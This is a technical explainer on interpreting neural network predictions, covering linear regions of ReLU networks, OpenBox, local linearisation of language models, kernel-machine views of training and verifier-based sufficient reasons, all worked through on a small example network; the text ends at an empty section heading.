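# Explaining a neural network's prediction: reading activations over data and describing the learned function mathematically

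## What it means to ask why a network made a prediction

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear step, usually many times. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are called weights, or parameters. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. The function the network now computes is called the learned function, and a prediction is its value at one input.

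*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) starts with a function that takes a list of measurements and returns a single number, the score. The decision is made by comparing the score with a threshold or, when there are several classes, by picking the class with the highest score. For example, the inputs might be a patient's clinical variables and the score the evidence for a disease. A doctor has good reason to ask where the score came from, because the network may have learned to rely on an artefact of image quality that happens to accompany the disease in the training data.

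Researchers typically cannot say how a large network does what it does, even though they have complete access to it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a researcher with the network in hand has every weight and can compute every intermediate number exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any value midway through the calculation. Biologists have no comparable access to a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internals, as a natural science with formal objects. Its researchers make observations to understand mathematics they already have in full, whereas physicists use mathematics to describe what they observe.

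That leaves two ways to explain a prediction. The first, mathematical description, is to derive a formula for the learned function, or prove a statement about it, from the weights. The second, activation reading, is to run the network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes internally (its activations), and infer what they represent.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs "yes" if its score is positive and "no" otherwise.

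h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2 + 0.5

ReLU, the non-linear step, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The two hidden units, h1 and h2, produce the activations. The network has nine weights, counting h2's bias of zero. At the input (2, 1), h1 is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and h2 is 2 − 1 = 1. The score is then 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the output is "yes".

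| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −3.5 | no |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | no |

Both routes are easy here. The second line shows that h2 is positive exactly when x1 exceeds x2, and someone who had never seen the formula could guess the same from a longer version of the table.

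Larger networks stack many such layers. The ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this total in two steps. First, each attention head compares a position with others, uses the comparison to decide how much weight each one gets, and adds a weighted mix of their information. Then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies by weights, applies ReLU and multiplies by weights again, as the small network above does, but with far more units.

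*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the starting vectors and the outputs of every attention head and feed-forward layer up to that point. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that the survey treats as roughly a fixed factor for any one input. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

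A language model's prediction is therefore the set of scores it gives possible next tokens in a single step. The learned function does not include the random draw that picks a token, or any search tools or extra prompting a company adds to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist on this boundary, although people mostly deal with the whole system. Even within the model, most current methods trace the computation for one specific token, and summarising the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult, according to Barez and colleagues.

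### What "why yes?" might be asking

Asking why the small network output "yes" at (2, 1) could mean asking which inputs produced the score. A common way to find out is to remove an input and see how far the score drops, which Samek and colleagues call occlusion analysis. Setting x2 to zero takes the score from 1.5 to −3.5, so x2 seems to have contributed 5. Setting only x1 to zero gives a score of 0.5, so x1 contributed 1. By this measure, both inputs counted in favour of "yes". But increasing x1 slightly, from 2 to 2.1, lowers the score to 1.4, so by that measure x1 counted against "yes". Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the actual input with one where x1 is absent, and the second compares it with one where x1 is slightly larger. The claim that x1 "contributed positively" therefore has a clear meaning only if it specifies the comparison.

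Somebody else may want to know what would have reversed the output. Lowering x2 to 0.7 or raising x1 to 3.5 would have reversed it, because either change brings the score to exactly zero. Removing x1 would not have reversed it. This question matters in practice when a network has rated a patient's health or a material's strength as low, and Samek and colleagues mention therapies and adjusted compounds as actions an explanation could suggest.

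An engineer could be asking about the internal steps: the first unit added 4 to the score, the second subtracted 3, and the constant added 0.5. We can't determine these steps from the input and output alone because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, and one may use a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

Finally, an explanation that is true for one input may be false for another. At (0, 1) the network also outputs "yes", but both units are at zero and the output comes entirely from the constant. "The first unit outweighed the second" is therefore true of the earlier "yes" but false of this one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces two lines of research to this difference. Work on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" has produced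 methods for crediting inputs, while mechanistic interpretability comes from work on the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" The same split has since appeared within the second line, where some researchers look for the components that suffice for a capability across a whole dataset and others trace what happened on one query.

### Four tests for an answer

Whichever question someone has in mind, the same tests apply to the answer.

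1. Does it reproduce the output?
2. Over which inputs does it hold?
3. Would changing what it cites change the output?
4. Can a person follow it?

The sum of the two inputs is not enough to explain the "yes" at (2, 1). The rule that the output is "yes" when the sum is more than 1 is easy to follow and gives the right output there, though not the score. But it fails at (2, 0), where the sum is 2 and the output is "no". The effect of changing the sum also depends on which input changes. Lowering x1 from 2 to −0.5 reduces the sum to 0.5 and the output is still "yes", but lowering x2 from 1 to −1.5 instead reduces the sum to the same 0.5 and the output becomes "no".

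Reproducing the output is the weakest of the four demands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "behaviourally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatorily faithful" only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The difference matters because a wrong explanation can fit a lot of data. In the small network, the second unit is zero and the score is 0.5 or more whenever x2 is at least as large as x1. A researcher who saw only such examples would find that the rule "always yes" fit all of them.

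By the very demanding standard of Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation of one prediction can meet a much lower standard, provided that it includes the range of inputs over which it holds.

Explaining how a prediction would change requires separating causes from correlations, and observation alone cannot do that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. Third, it must be possible to make the network err in the expected direction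 by inserting the pattern into a run where the property is absent. Recording activations over data can establish the first condition, but the other two require an intervention.

Whether a person can follow an explanation depends on the person. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a small network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and below-average age count towards the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag counts partly against it. A non-specialist will understand cement and age but not the relevance of the slag. The explanation needed also depends on its purpose, since someone who wants to steer a model crudely can use a rougher one than someone who has to guarantee the model's behaviour.

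### Why the weights are not enough

We can answer any "why" question about a network by writing out the weights and doing the arithmetic, and no answer can do better on the first test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the record of that arithmetic at a given input the straightforward explanation. It is a formal proof that the function has this value at this input. It also satisfies their definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must concern the model itself and not the system around it, refer to things that really exist in the model, give a step-by-step causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

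They still count it as a bad explanation. It compresses nothing, treats every input as a separate case, and yields no new predictions. Many of the weights could each change slightly without much effect on performance, so most of the details it lists matter little to the result. The complaint has little force for the nine-weight network above, because a patient reader can keep the whole explanation in mind, but nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights.

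Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the full set of weights describes a network completely but gives no grasp of how it works. Understanding needs a compact description, which may not exist for some tasks. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe well, but nobody has a comparable list for Go. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They therefore suggest understanding such a network through the code that makes it, and conjecture that brains, too, may be easier to understand through their rules of development and learning. They leave open the possibility that somebody will find a compact description of the trained network.

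Explaining a network by its training code is reasonable if the aim is to understand how such systems come about, but it does not help much with a single prediction. The same hundred lines of code, run on different data, give different weights and a different output for the same patient, and the reason for that output is in the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that compactness is not sufficient for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but explains nothing more.

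They take the opposite view, which they call Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that humans can understand everything that matters in the behaviour of such systems (the strong version) or most of it (the weak version). The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which affect the computation but can't be translated into terms people understand. They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the conjecture is true, so it is better read as a statement of what the field needs to be true than as a reason for confidence.

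Even if a compact account exists, there may be more than one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid but contradictory mechanistic explanations of the same model. To choose between rival explanations, they list explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science and rank three highest. A good explanation should be simple, fruitful and hard to vary. A fruitful explanation fits data nobody had when it was proposed, and one that is hard to vary can't be patched to absorb a failed prediction without becoming worse. These criteria are sensible, but they don't decide every case, because accuracy and simplicity can conflict and the field has no agreed measure of simplicity.

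Most of this pessimism and optimism concerns whole networks. Explaining one prediction is a smaller task, and a prediction may have a short, exact explanation even when the learned function has no short one. For example, both units of the small network are on at (2, 1), and whenever both are on, the score is a single linear formula in x1 and x2.

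## Writing out the function at one input

A ReLU unit multiplies the number it receives by 1 if that number is positive and by 0 otherwise. If we know which units are on at a given input, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0 and get the same score. The remaining steps are additions and multiplications by fixed weights, which combine into a single linear formula plus a constant.

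At (2, 1) both units of the small network are on, so both multipliers are 1:

score = 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = −x1 + 5·x2 − 1.5

Putting in x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 gives −2 + 5 − 1.5 = 1.5, as before. The derivation assumed only that both units are on, so the same formula holds wherever x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2. A set of inputs that switch the same units on and off is called a linear region, and the small network has four of them.

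| Units on | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 5·x2 − 1.5 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −3·x1 + 3·x2 + 0.5 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5 |

The same argument applies to deeper networks. Once we know which first-layer units are on, the input to each second-layer unit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. The signs of these values determine which second-layer units are on, so the third layer also receives linear functions plus constants, and so on to the output. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, writes the whole network as a product of matrices. Each layer's weight matrix is followed by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

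A unit is on when a linear inequality holds, so every region has flat boundaries. Each region is a convex polytope, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

### Reading the coefficients

Near (2, 1), a small increase in x1 lowers the score by the same amount, while a small increase in x2 raises it by five times as much. On the other side of the line x1 = x2, the formula is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5, so the coefficient of x1 changes from negative to positive. The network outputs "yes" at both (2, 1) and (1, 2), but x1 counts against "yes" at (2, 1) and in favour of it at (1, 2).

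The flip also explains why removing x1 and increasing it both lowered the score at (2, 1) in the previous section. As x1 falls from 2 to 1, its coefficient is −1 and the score rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Below 1, the second unit is off and the coefficient is 2, so the score falls to 0.5 by the time x1 reaches zero, a net loss of 1.

With x1 held at 2, the score is 5·x2 − 3.5, so the answer reverses at x2 = 0.7. This threshold is right only because (2, 0.7) is in the same region as (2, 1). The formula at (1, 2) falls below zero when the inputs sum to less than 0.75, but this is outside its region, which ends where the sum is 1. At (0, 0.5), the formula gives −0.5, a "no", while the network's actual score is 0.5, a "yes". Anyone using a linear formula to work out what would have changed a prediction has to check that the altered input is in the same region as the original.

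The formula also doesn't show the internal steps that produced each coefficient. The −1 on x1 is the sum of +2 through the first unit and −3 through the second. Satkiewicz expands whole networks this way, as a sum over every path from an input to the output. Deep networks have far more paths than weights. Because each coefficient is a sum over paths, a coefficient near zero can mean either that the input has little effect along any path or that large effects cancel.

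### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned the derivation into a procedure called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They favoured it over studying hidden neurons, arguing that visualising or labelling neurons gives useful qualitative insight into each one but little quantitative understanding of the whole network. They also objected to training a simpler model to imitate the network, since nothing guarantees that the imitation matches the original.

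OpenBox runs an input through the network, notes which units are on and multiplies out the weights to get a linear formula. The formula's coefficients explain the class, and the inequalities that bound the region explain why this formula applies. At (2, 1), the output is "yes" because 5·x2 exceeds x1 + 1.5, and that comparison applies because x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is more than 1. In bigger networks many of the inequalities are redundant, and OpenBox discards those.

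Chu and colleagues tried the method on a made-up problem with two inputs and on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network for the made-up problem had 22 hidden units, which allows 2^22 (about 4.2 million) possible on-off patterns, but its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions. The image networks had 10 hidden units each, which allows 1,024 patterns. The 8,000 training images fell into 78 regions for ankle boots against bags and 23 for coats against pullovers.

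These counts cover only the regions that contain training inputs, because the algorithm goes through those inputs and adds a formula for each new on-off pattern it finds. The full set of formulas is mathematically equivalent to the network, but OpenBox's list may be incomplete. OpenBox can still explain any single prediction, because it can compute the formula for a new input that falls in an unlisted region. However, the list cannot support claims about untried inputs. For instance, if x2 were never smaller than x1 in the small network's training data, the list would have two formulas, neither with a negative coefficient.

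Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME does not need the network's weights; it makes many altered copies of an input, collects the network's outputs for them and fits a simple model to the results. LIME was too slow to process every test image within 24 hours, so the comparison used 600 images from each clothing task. OpenBox matched the network's probabilities on every image. LIME's simple models came close on boots and bags but were far off on coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

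That match was guaranteed, since OpenBox only rearranges the network's own arithmetic. A more informative experiment was to set the most heavily weighted pixels to zero and measure how much the network's probability changed. On average, it changed more when the pixels were chosen by OpenBox than when the same number were chosen by LIME. OpenBox was also more consistent. For about half the images, it gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical coefficients, up to scale, whereas LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less alike. However, LIME describes a wider neighbourhood, which may be what a user wants when the input is close to a boundary and the exact formula holds only for tiny changes.

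The coefficients were easiest to read on the easiest task. For boots against bags, they highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. For coats against pullovers, the network was more accurate on test images than an ordinary linear classifier (86.8% against 83.9%), but Chu and colleagues describe its coefficients as "cluttered" and possibly hard to understand. They then trained a second network whose weights had to be sparse and non-negative. Its coefficients clearly showed the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover, and its accuracy was 86.7%. More than 98% of the training images fell in a single region of this network, so one formula covered nearly all of them. This is good evidence for training a network with such constraints if its predictions will need to be explained, but it does not make the first network's predictions easier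 to read.

### How many regions there are

Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture propose using these regions as the basic elements for describing what a network has learned, an approach they call the polytope lens. Each region, or polytope, has a code with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The codes of neighbouring polytopes usually differ in one digit, so their formulas should be similar unless some weights are unusually large. If a network has to treat two inputs alike, it can place them in nearby polytopes, and a group of such polytopes might correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

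In the small network, the formulas on either side of x1 = x2 differ by the second unit's contribution, −3·(x1 − x2). A weight of −3 is large for this network, so the coefficient on x1 has opposite signs in the two formulas, even though their regions are adjacent. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar formulas. This holds on average, but anyone relying on it for one prediction would have to check the coefficients on both sides.

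They acknowledge that polytopes are much harder to reason about than individual directions in a network's activations, and that the extra predictive power has to justify the added difficulty. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of polytopes, which grows exponentially as a network gains neurons, at a rate that depends on where the neurons are added. *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, 2026) reviews results showing that the maximum number of regions grows polynomially with the number of units per layer but exponentially with the number of layers.

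Depth has this effect because boundaries can bend. Each first-layer unit has a straight boundary, but a unit in a later layer receives a different linear function in each region of the earlier layers, so its boundary changes direction wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. The line between "yes" and "no" in the small network also bends. Where both units are on, it follows x2 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3. It leaves that region at (7/12, 5/12), beyond which only the second unit is on and the line follows x2 = x1 − 1/6. If we fed the score into another ReLU, that unit's boundary would have the same bend and cut through the two regions at different angles.

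Geometry also helps explain some of OpenBox's low counts, which Chu and colleagues attribute to strong correlations between units. Sattelberg points out that three lines can divide a plane into at most seven parts, not eight, and that the limit for a deep network is the product of the limits for its layers. For the made-up problem, with two inputs and layers of 4, 16 and 2 units, the limit is 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028 regions. The 266 should therefore be compared with about six thousand, since most of the 4.2 million patterns are impossible. The image networks have 784 inputs and only eight units in their first layer, so this limit does not reduce their 1,024 patterns. Their low counts must come from the weights, the training images or both.

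One can also write out the formula for every region. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) converts a whole ReLU network into something like a decision tree. For the small network, the tree would test whether x1 + x2 is more than 1 and whether x1 is more than x2, then give one of the four formulas in the table. The conversion removes any test whose result follows from earlier ones. The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network, and one can use it to find all the inputs that lead to a given class, or all those on which two networks differ. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Guarantees over a range of inputs usually need methods that avoid listing every region.

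### When the exact formula is hard to read

For a single prediction, the number of regions hardly matters, because only one of them contains the input. But the exact formula can still be hard to interpret, because it can have thousands of coefficients with no visible pattern. Sattelberg displayed the coefficients of several networks as pictures, using a handwritten zero as the input. For networks with one fully connected hidden layer, the pictures loosely resembled blurry digits. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the non-zero coefficients lay only where the handwritten digit had ink. In ResNet and Inception, much larger networks first trained to classify photographs, the coefficients spread over the whole image and were much less interpretable.

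The training method also affected how the coefficients looked. Sattelberg trained the fully connected networks with stochastic gradient descent and with AdamW, a variant that adapts its step size for each weight. Accuracy was about 97% in every case, and both sets of formulas were equally exact. The coefficients from stochastic gradient descent looked like digits, whereas those from AdamW were jagged and harder to recognise. A reader who judged the networks by how sensible their coefficients looked would have preferred the first group, although both were about equally accurate.

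Satkiewicz argues that the coefficients look messy partly because of local noise. A unit counts fully towards them when it is barely on and not at all when it is barely off, so a tiny change in the input can rearrange the coefficients. Satkiewicz therefore replaces the ones and zeros with values that rise gradually with how strongly each unit is driven, leaving the network's prediction unchanged. On three standard image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, the softened coefficients showed detailed, recognisable features related to the class in question.

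The softened coefficients are no longer the slopes of the learned function at that input. Satkiewicz suggests that they approximate a simpler linear model the network has learned underneath the noise, but this is a hypothesis, and recognisable pictures are weak evidence for it. The method may reveal what matters over a wider neighbourhood, or it may filter out sensitivities that affected the prediction. Telling these apart requires changing the features it highlights and checking whether the output responds as expected.

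### Multipliers for networks without ReLU

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no linear regions, but we can still write an exact product of matrices at one input. Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, divide each unit's output by the number that went into it and use the ratio as the unit's multiplier. For ReLU the ratio is 1 or 0, as before, but other functions can give other values. The method fails only if the number going in is exactly zero. They multiply everything together, including the input values, to get one matrix per input, and the entries in each row add up to the score for one class. For the small network at (2, 1), if we treat the constant as an extra input, the matrix has the single row −2, 5, −1.5, which adds up to 1.5.

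Leblanc and colleagues derive these matrices from the theory of quiver representations, a branch of algebra that studies networks of linear maps. They prove that the matrix stays the same when a network's hidden units are rescaled without changing its function. In the small network, we could double the weights and constant going into the first unit and halve the weight coming out. The unit's activation at (2, 1) would be 4 instead of 2, but every score would be the same. They conclude that analyses based on hidden activations are inconsistent unless they account for such rescaling. That seems too strong for ReLU networks, since the rescaling changes how large an activation is but not which inputs turn the unit on. It is still a fair warning against comparing activation sizes across units or networks.

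They tested the matrices for detecting adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a network err, by measuring how far an input's matrix lies from those of the training data. This uses the matrix as a fingerprint of the computation, without requiring anyone to understand its entries.

### Freezing a language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies a similar idea to transformers. The starting point is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. Golden computes it after "detaching" certain terms, which means treating them as constants at the values they had for this particular prompt. There are three kinds:

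- In normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its spread, the divisor is constant.
- In the feed-forward layers, the non-linear factor is constant. Llama 3, for example, multiplies two quantities computed from the same vector, and only the one that has passed through a smooth curve gets this treatment.
- In attention, the weights that set how much each position draws from the others are constant, while the information it draws remains variable.

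Everything else is multiplication and addition, and many open-weight models have no added constants. The detached Jacobian therefore has one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, from which it computes the scores for the next token.

Golden reports that the reconstruction has a relative error of about 10^-6 with 32-bit numbers and about 10^-3 with 16-bit numbers. The method worked on several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The largest model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 with weights compressed to about four bits each.

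But the result is exact only for the prompt at which Golden computed it. For example, suppose a network computes x times x and the input is 3. Freezing one factor at 3 gives 3·x, which correctly produces 9. At 4 it gives 12, while the true answer is 16. Even at 3, its slope is 3, half the true slope of 6. The ordinary Jacobian gives the correct slopes, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce a transformer's output. In a ReLU network, the coefficients of a region give the correct slopes and, once we add the constant, the correct output.

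Golden's matrices reproduce the output almost perfectly, but matching the output is the weakest of the four tests for an explanation. At (2, 1), even the formula 1.5·x2 gives the small network's score. The matrices deserve much more attention than such a formula because they come from the model's own weights and intermediate values. The tiny error confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it is not evidence that the matrices show what the prediction depended on.

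Golden most often uses the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Replacing "Marin" with another place changes the attention weights, the divisors and the feed-forward factors, so the matrices computed for the original prompt can't be used to work out what the model would then predict. They describe how information reached the output given those values, but they don't explain why the model attended to "Marin" as much as it did, because the reason lies in the values that Golden froze. Golden replies that there is little need to explore the space immediately around a prompt, because a prompt can only contain whole tokens. That is a reasonable answer to a worry about tiny changes, but it doesn't address replacing a word, which is a large change.

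To support the method, Golden analyzed the matrices with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix, even though each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has more than nine million entries. The tokens nearest the strongest output directions included plausible next words, such as "most" and "one". Those nearest the input directions included words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to it. Repeating the analysis at each layer showed roughly where a prediction formed. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the word "only" appeared at layer 19, and the early layers were unintelligible.

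Golden also used the matrices to change what models wrote. When Golden blended a middle layer's matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" into the processing of "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models, but they suggest that the matrices capture something the later layers can use, which accurate reconstruction alone could not show. The method takes a lot of computation even for a single token, so it currently suits close study of a few predictions.

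### The prediction as a sum over training examples

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proposed another exact rewriting, which divides the prediction among the training examples instead of the input's parts. A kernel machine compares a new input with stored examples and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples, and each change slightly shifts the output for every possible input. Adding up these shifts for one input, example by example, gives the final prediction.

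For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts w·x and starts with w at zero. The training examples are the input 1 with target 2 and the input 2 with target 1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves w to 0.4, so the prediction for the input 3 is 1.2. The first example contributed 0.1 × 2 × (1 × 3) = 0.6 to this prediction, and the second contributed 0.1 × 1 × (2 × 3) = 0.6. In each calculation, the first number is the learning rate, the second is the model's error on that example before the step, and the product in brackets is the similarity between the example and the new input.

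In a real network, two inputs are similar in this sense if the same small changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. This similarity changes during training, so the sum has to cover all of training. Domingos's version is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes it exact for steps of ordinary size by tracking how the output changes along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones.

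The sum can help trace a strange prediction to odd training data. It does not show which features make two examples similar, because the measure of similarity is computed from the weights being explained. If a pullover in the training data contributes heavily to the prediction for a picture of a coat, the cause could be the collar, the brightness or the background. Large networks are also trained on far more examples than anyone could read, and the prediction may be a small remainder after many positive and negative terms cancel.

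The size of a term also doesn't generally measure how much the prediction would change if that example were left out of training. In the one-step model above it does, and deleting the first example would lower the prediction by 0.6. After many steps this no longer holds, because training without the example would have followed a different path and changed all the other terms. The terms also depend on the training history, which the finished network does not contain. Two training runs that reached identical weights by different paths, and so learned the same function, could divide the same prediction among the examples differently.

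## Proving what holds over many inputs

The formula at (2, 1) holds only while both units stay on. To know whether the answer would still be "yes" after larger changes to the input, we need a statement that covers several linear regions at once. We can sometimes prove one without writing out the formula for every region.

Suppose both inputs of the small network can take any value from 0 to 3. If we hold x2 at 1 and vary x1, the score rises from 0.5 at x1 = 0 to 2.5 at x1 = 1, then falls back to 0.5 at x1 = 3. The score stays above zero throughout, so x2 = 1 guarantees a "yes". Holding x1 at 2 doesn't guarantee a "yes", because the score at (2, 0) is −3.5.

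A set of input values that guarantees the prediction in this way is called a sufficient reason. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) requires the guarantee to hold for all values of the other inputs within a stated distance of their original ones. The full set of input values is always a sufficient reason, so only small sufficient reasons are informative. A sufficient reason is minimal if letting any one of its inputs vary would break the guarantee. At (2, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is x2 = 1.

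Removing x1 by setting it to zero lowered the score by 1, so x1 got some of the credit for the "yes". But the sufficient reason leaves x1 out, because no value of x1 from 0 to 3 can turn the "yes" into a "no" as long as x2 stays at 1.

A prediction can also have several minimal sufficient reasons. At (0, 1), x1 = 0 alone guarantees a "yes", because the second unit then stays off whatever x2 is. But x2 = 1 alone also guarantees a "yes", and the definition gives no basis for choosing between the two reasons.

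### How a verifier finds a sufficient reason

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva showed how to compute sufficient reasons for neural networks with automated reasoning tools. A simple procedure starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the prediction stays the same for all allowed values of the released inputs. If it succeeds, the input stays released. If it finds values that change the prediction, the input is permanently fixed at its original value again.

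At (2, 1), releasing x1 succeeds, but also releasing x2 fails because (2, 0) gives a "no", so x2 = 1 remains as the reason. The reason can depend on which input is released first. At (0, 1), releasing x1 first leaves x2 = 1, while releasing x2 first leaves x1 = 0.

The verifier cannot try every value of x1, so it works with bounds. When x2 is 1 and x1 is between 0 and 3, h1 is between 0 and 3 and h2 is between 0 and 2. The simplest check combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which gives 2·0 − 3·2 + 0.5 = −5.5. This bound proves nothing because it is below zero. It is far too low because h1 is 0 only when x1 is 0, while h2 is 2 only when x1 is 3.

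A better check tracks how both units depend on x1. In this range, h1 equals x1, and h2 never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends, which is (2/3)·x1. The score is therefore at least 2·x1 − 2·x1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which proves the guarantee. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a more elaborate version of this idea, enclosing each uncertain ReLU in a triangle.

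In larger networks even these bounds are often too loose. The verifier then picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. For the small network, it could split on h2. With h2 off, the score is 2·x1 + 0.5, and with h2 on, it is 3.5 − x1. Both are at least 0.5 where they apply. If a case is still undecided, the verifier splits it again on another ReLU, searching for counterexamples as it goes. This method, called branch and bound, eventually reaches an answer, but the number of cases can double with each split. Practical verifiers therefore stop after a time limit and may return no answer.

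### Why larger networks are hard

Checking one candidate set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because it also requires a search through the possible sets, and a picture with 784 pixels has 2^784 of them. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this problem is among the hardest in the class Σ2P, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The one-at-a-time procedure avoids the search by finding a minimal set, which may not be the smallest.

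Much of the difficulty comes from inputs that interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that pass each input through its own subnetwork and add the results. How far one input can lower the score then does not depend on the others, so the inputs to hold fixed are those that could lower it most. This reduces the number of verifier checks from exponential in the number of inputs to logarithmic. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that finding the smallest set of inputs to hold fixed becomes Σ2P-hard again in additive networks whose subnetworks can each combine a few inputs. The small network has such an interaction, since the effect of x1 depends on whether x1 is above x2.

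According to De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, existing tools could find minimal sufficient reasons for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their program, FaVeX, tests input features in large groups before testing them one at a time, and reuses the case splits from earlier checks. It was up to 16 times faster than earlier procedures on small networks. On a digit classifier with 20 ReLUs, the sufficient reasons contained an average of about 71 of the 784 pixels when the other pixels could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

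The results were much weaker for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per check and changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The standard procedure took about four hours per image, averaged over three images, and left 452 pixels fixed. The verifier timed out on every one of those pixels without finding a counterexample, so nobody could tell which of them mattered.

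De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition to separate undecided pixels from those for which the verifier finds a counterexample. The undecided pixels may also vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This reduced the time to about 74 minutes per image. On average, the sufficient reason had 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided. The guarantee still holds if all 457 stay fixed. However, the counterexamples don't prove that each of the 207 pixels is needed, because a counterexample may also change undecided pixels, and a similar one might exist that leaves the pixel being tested fixed.

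This network had also been trained to make its robustness provable, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* both acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

### The range and the meaning of the inputs

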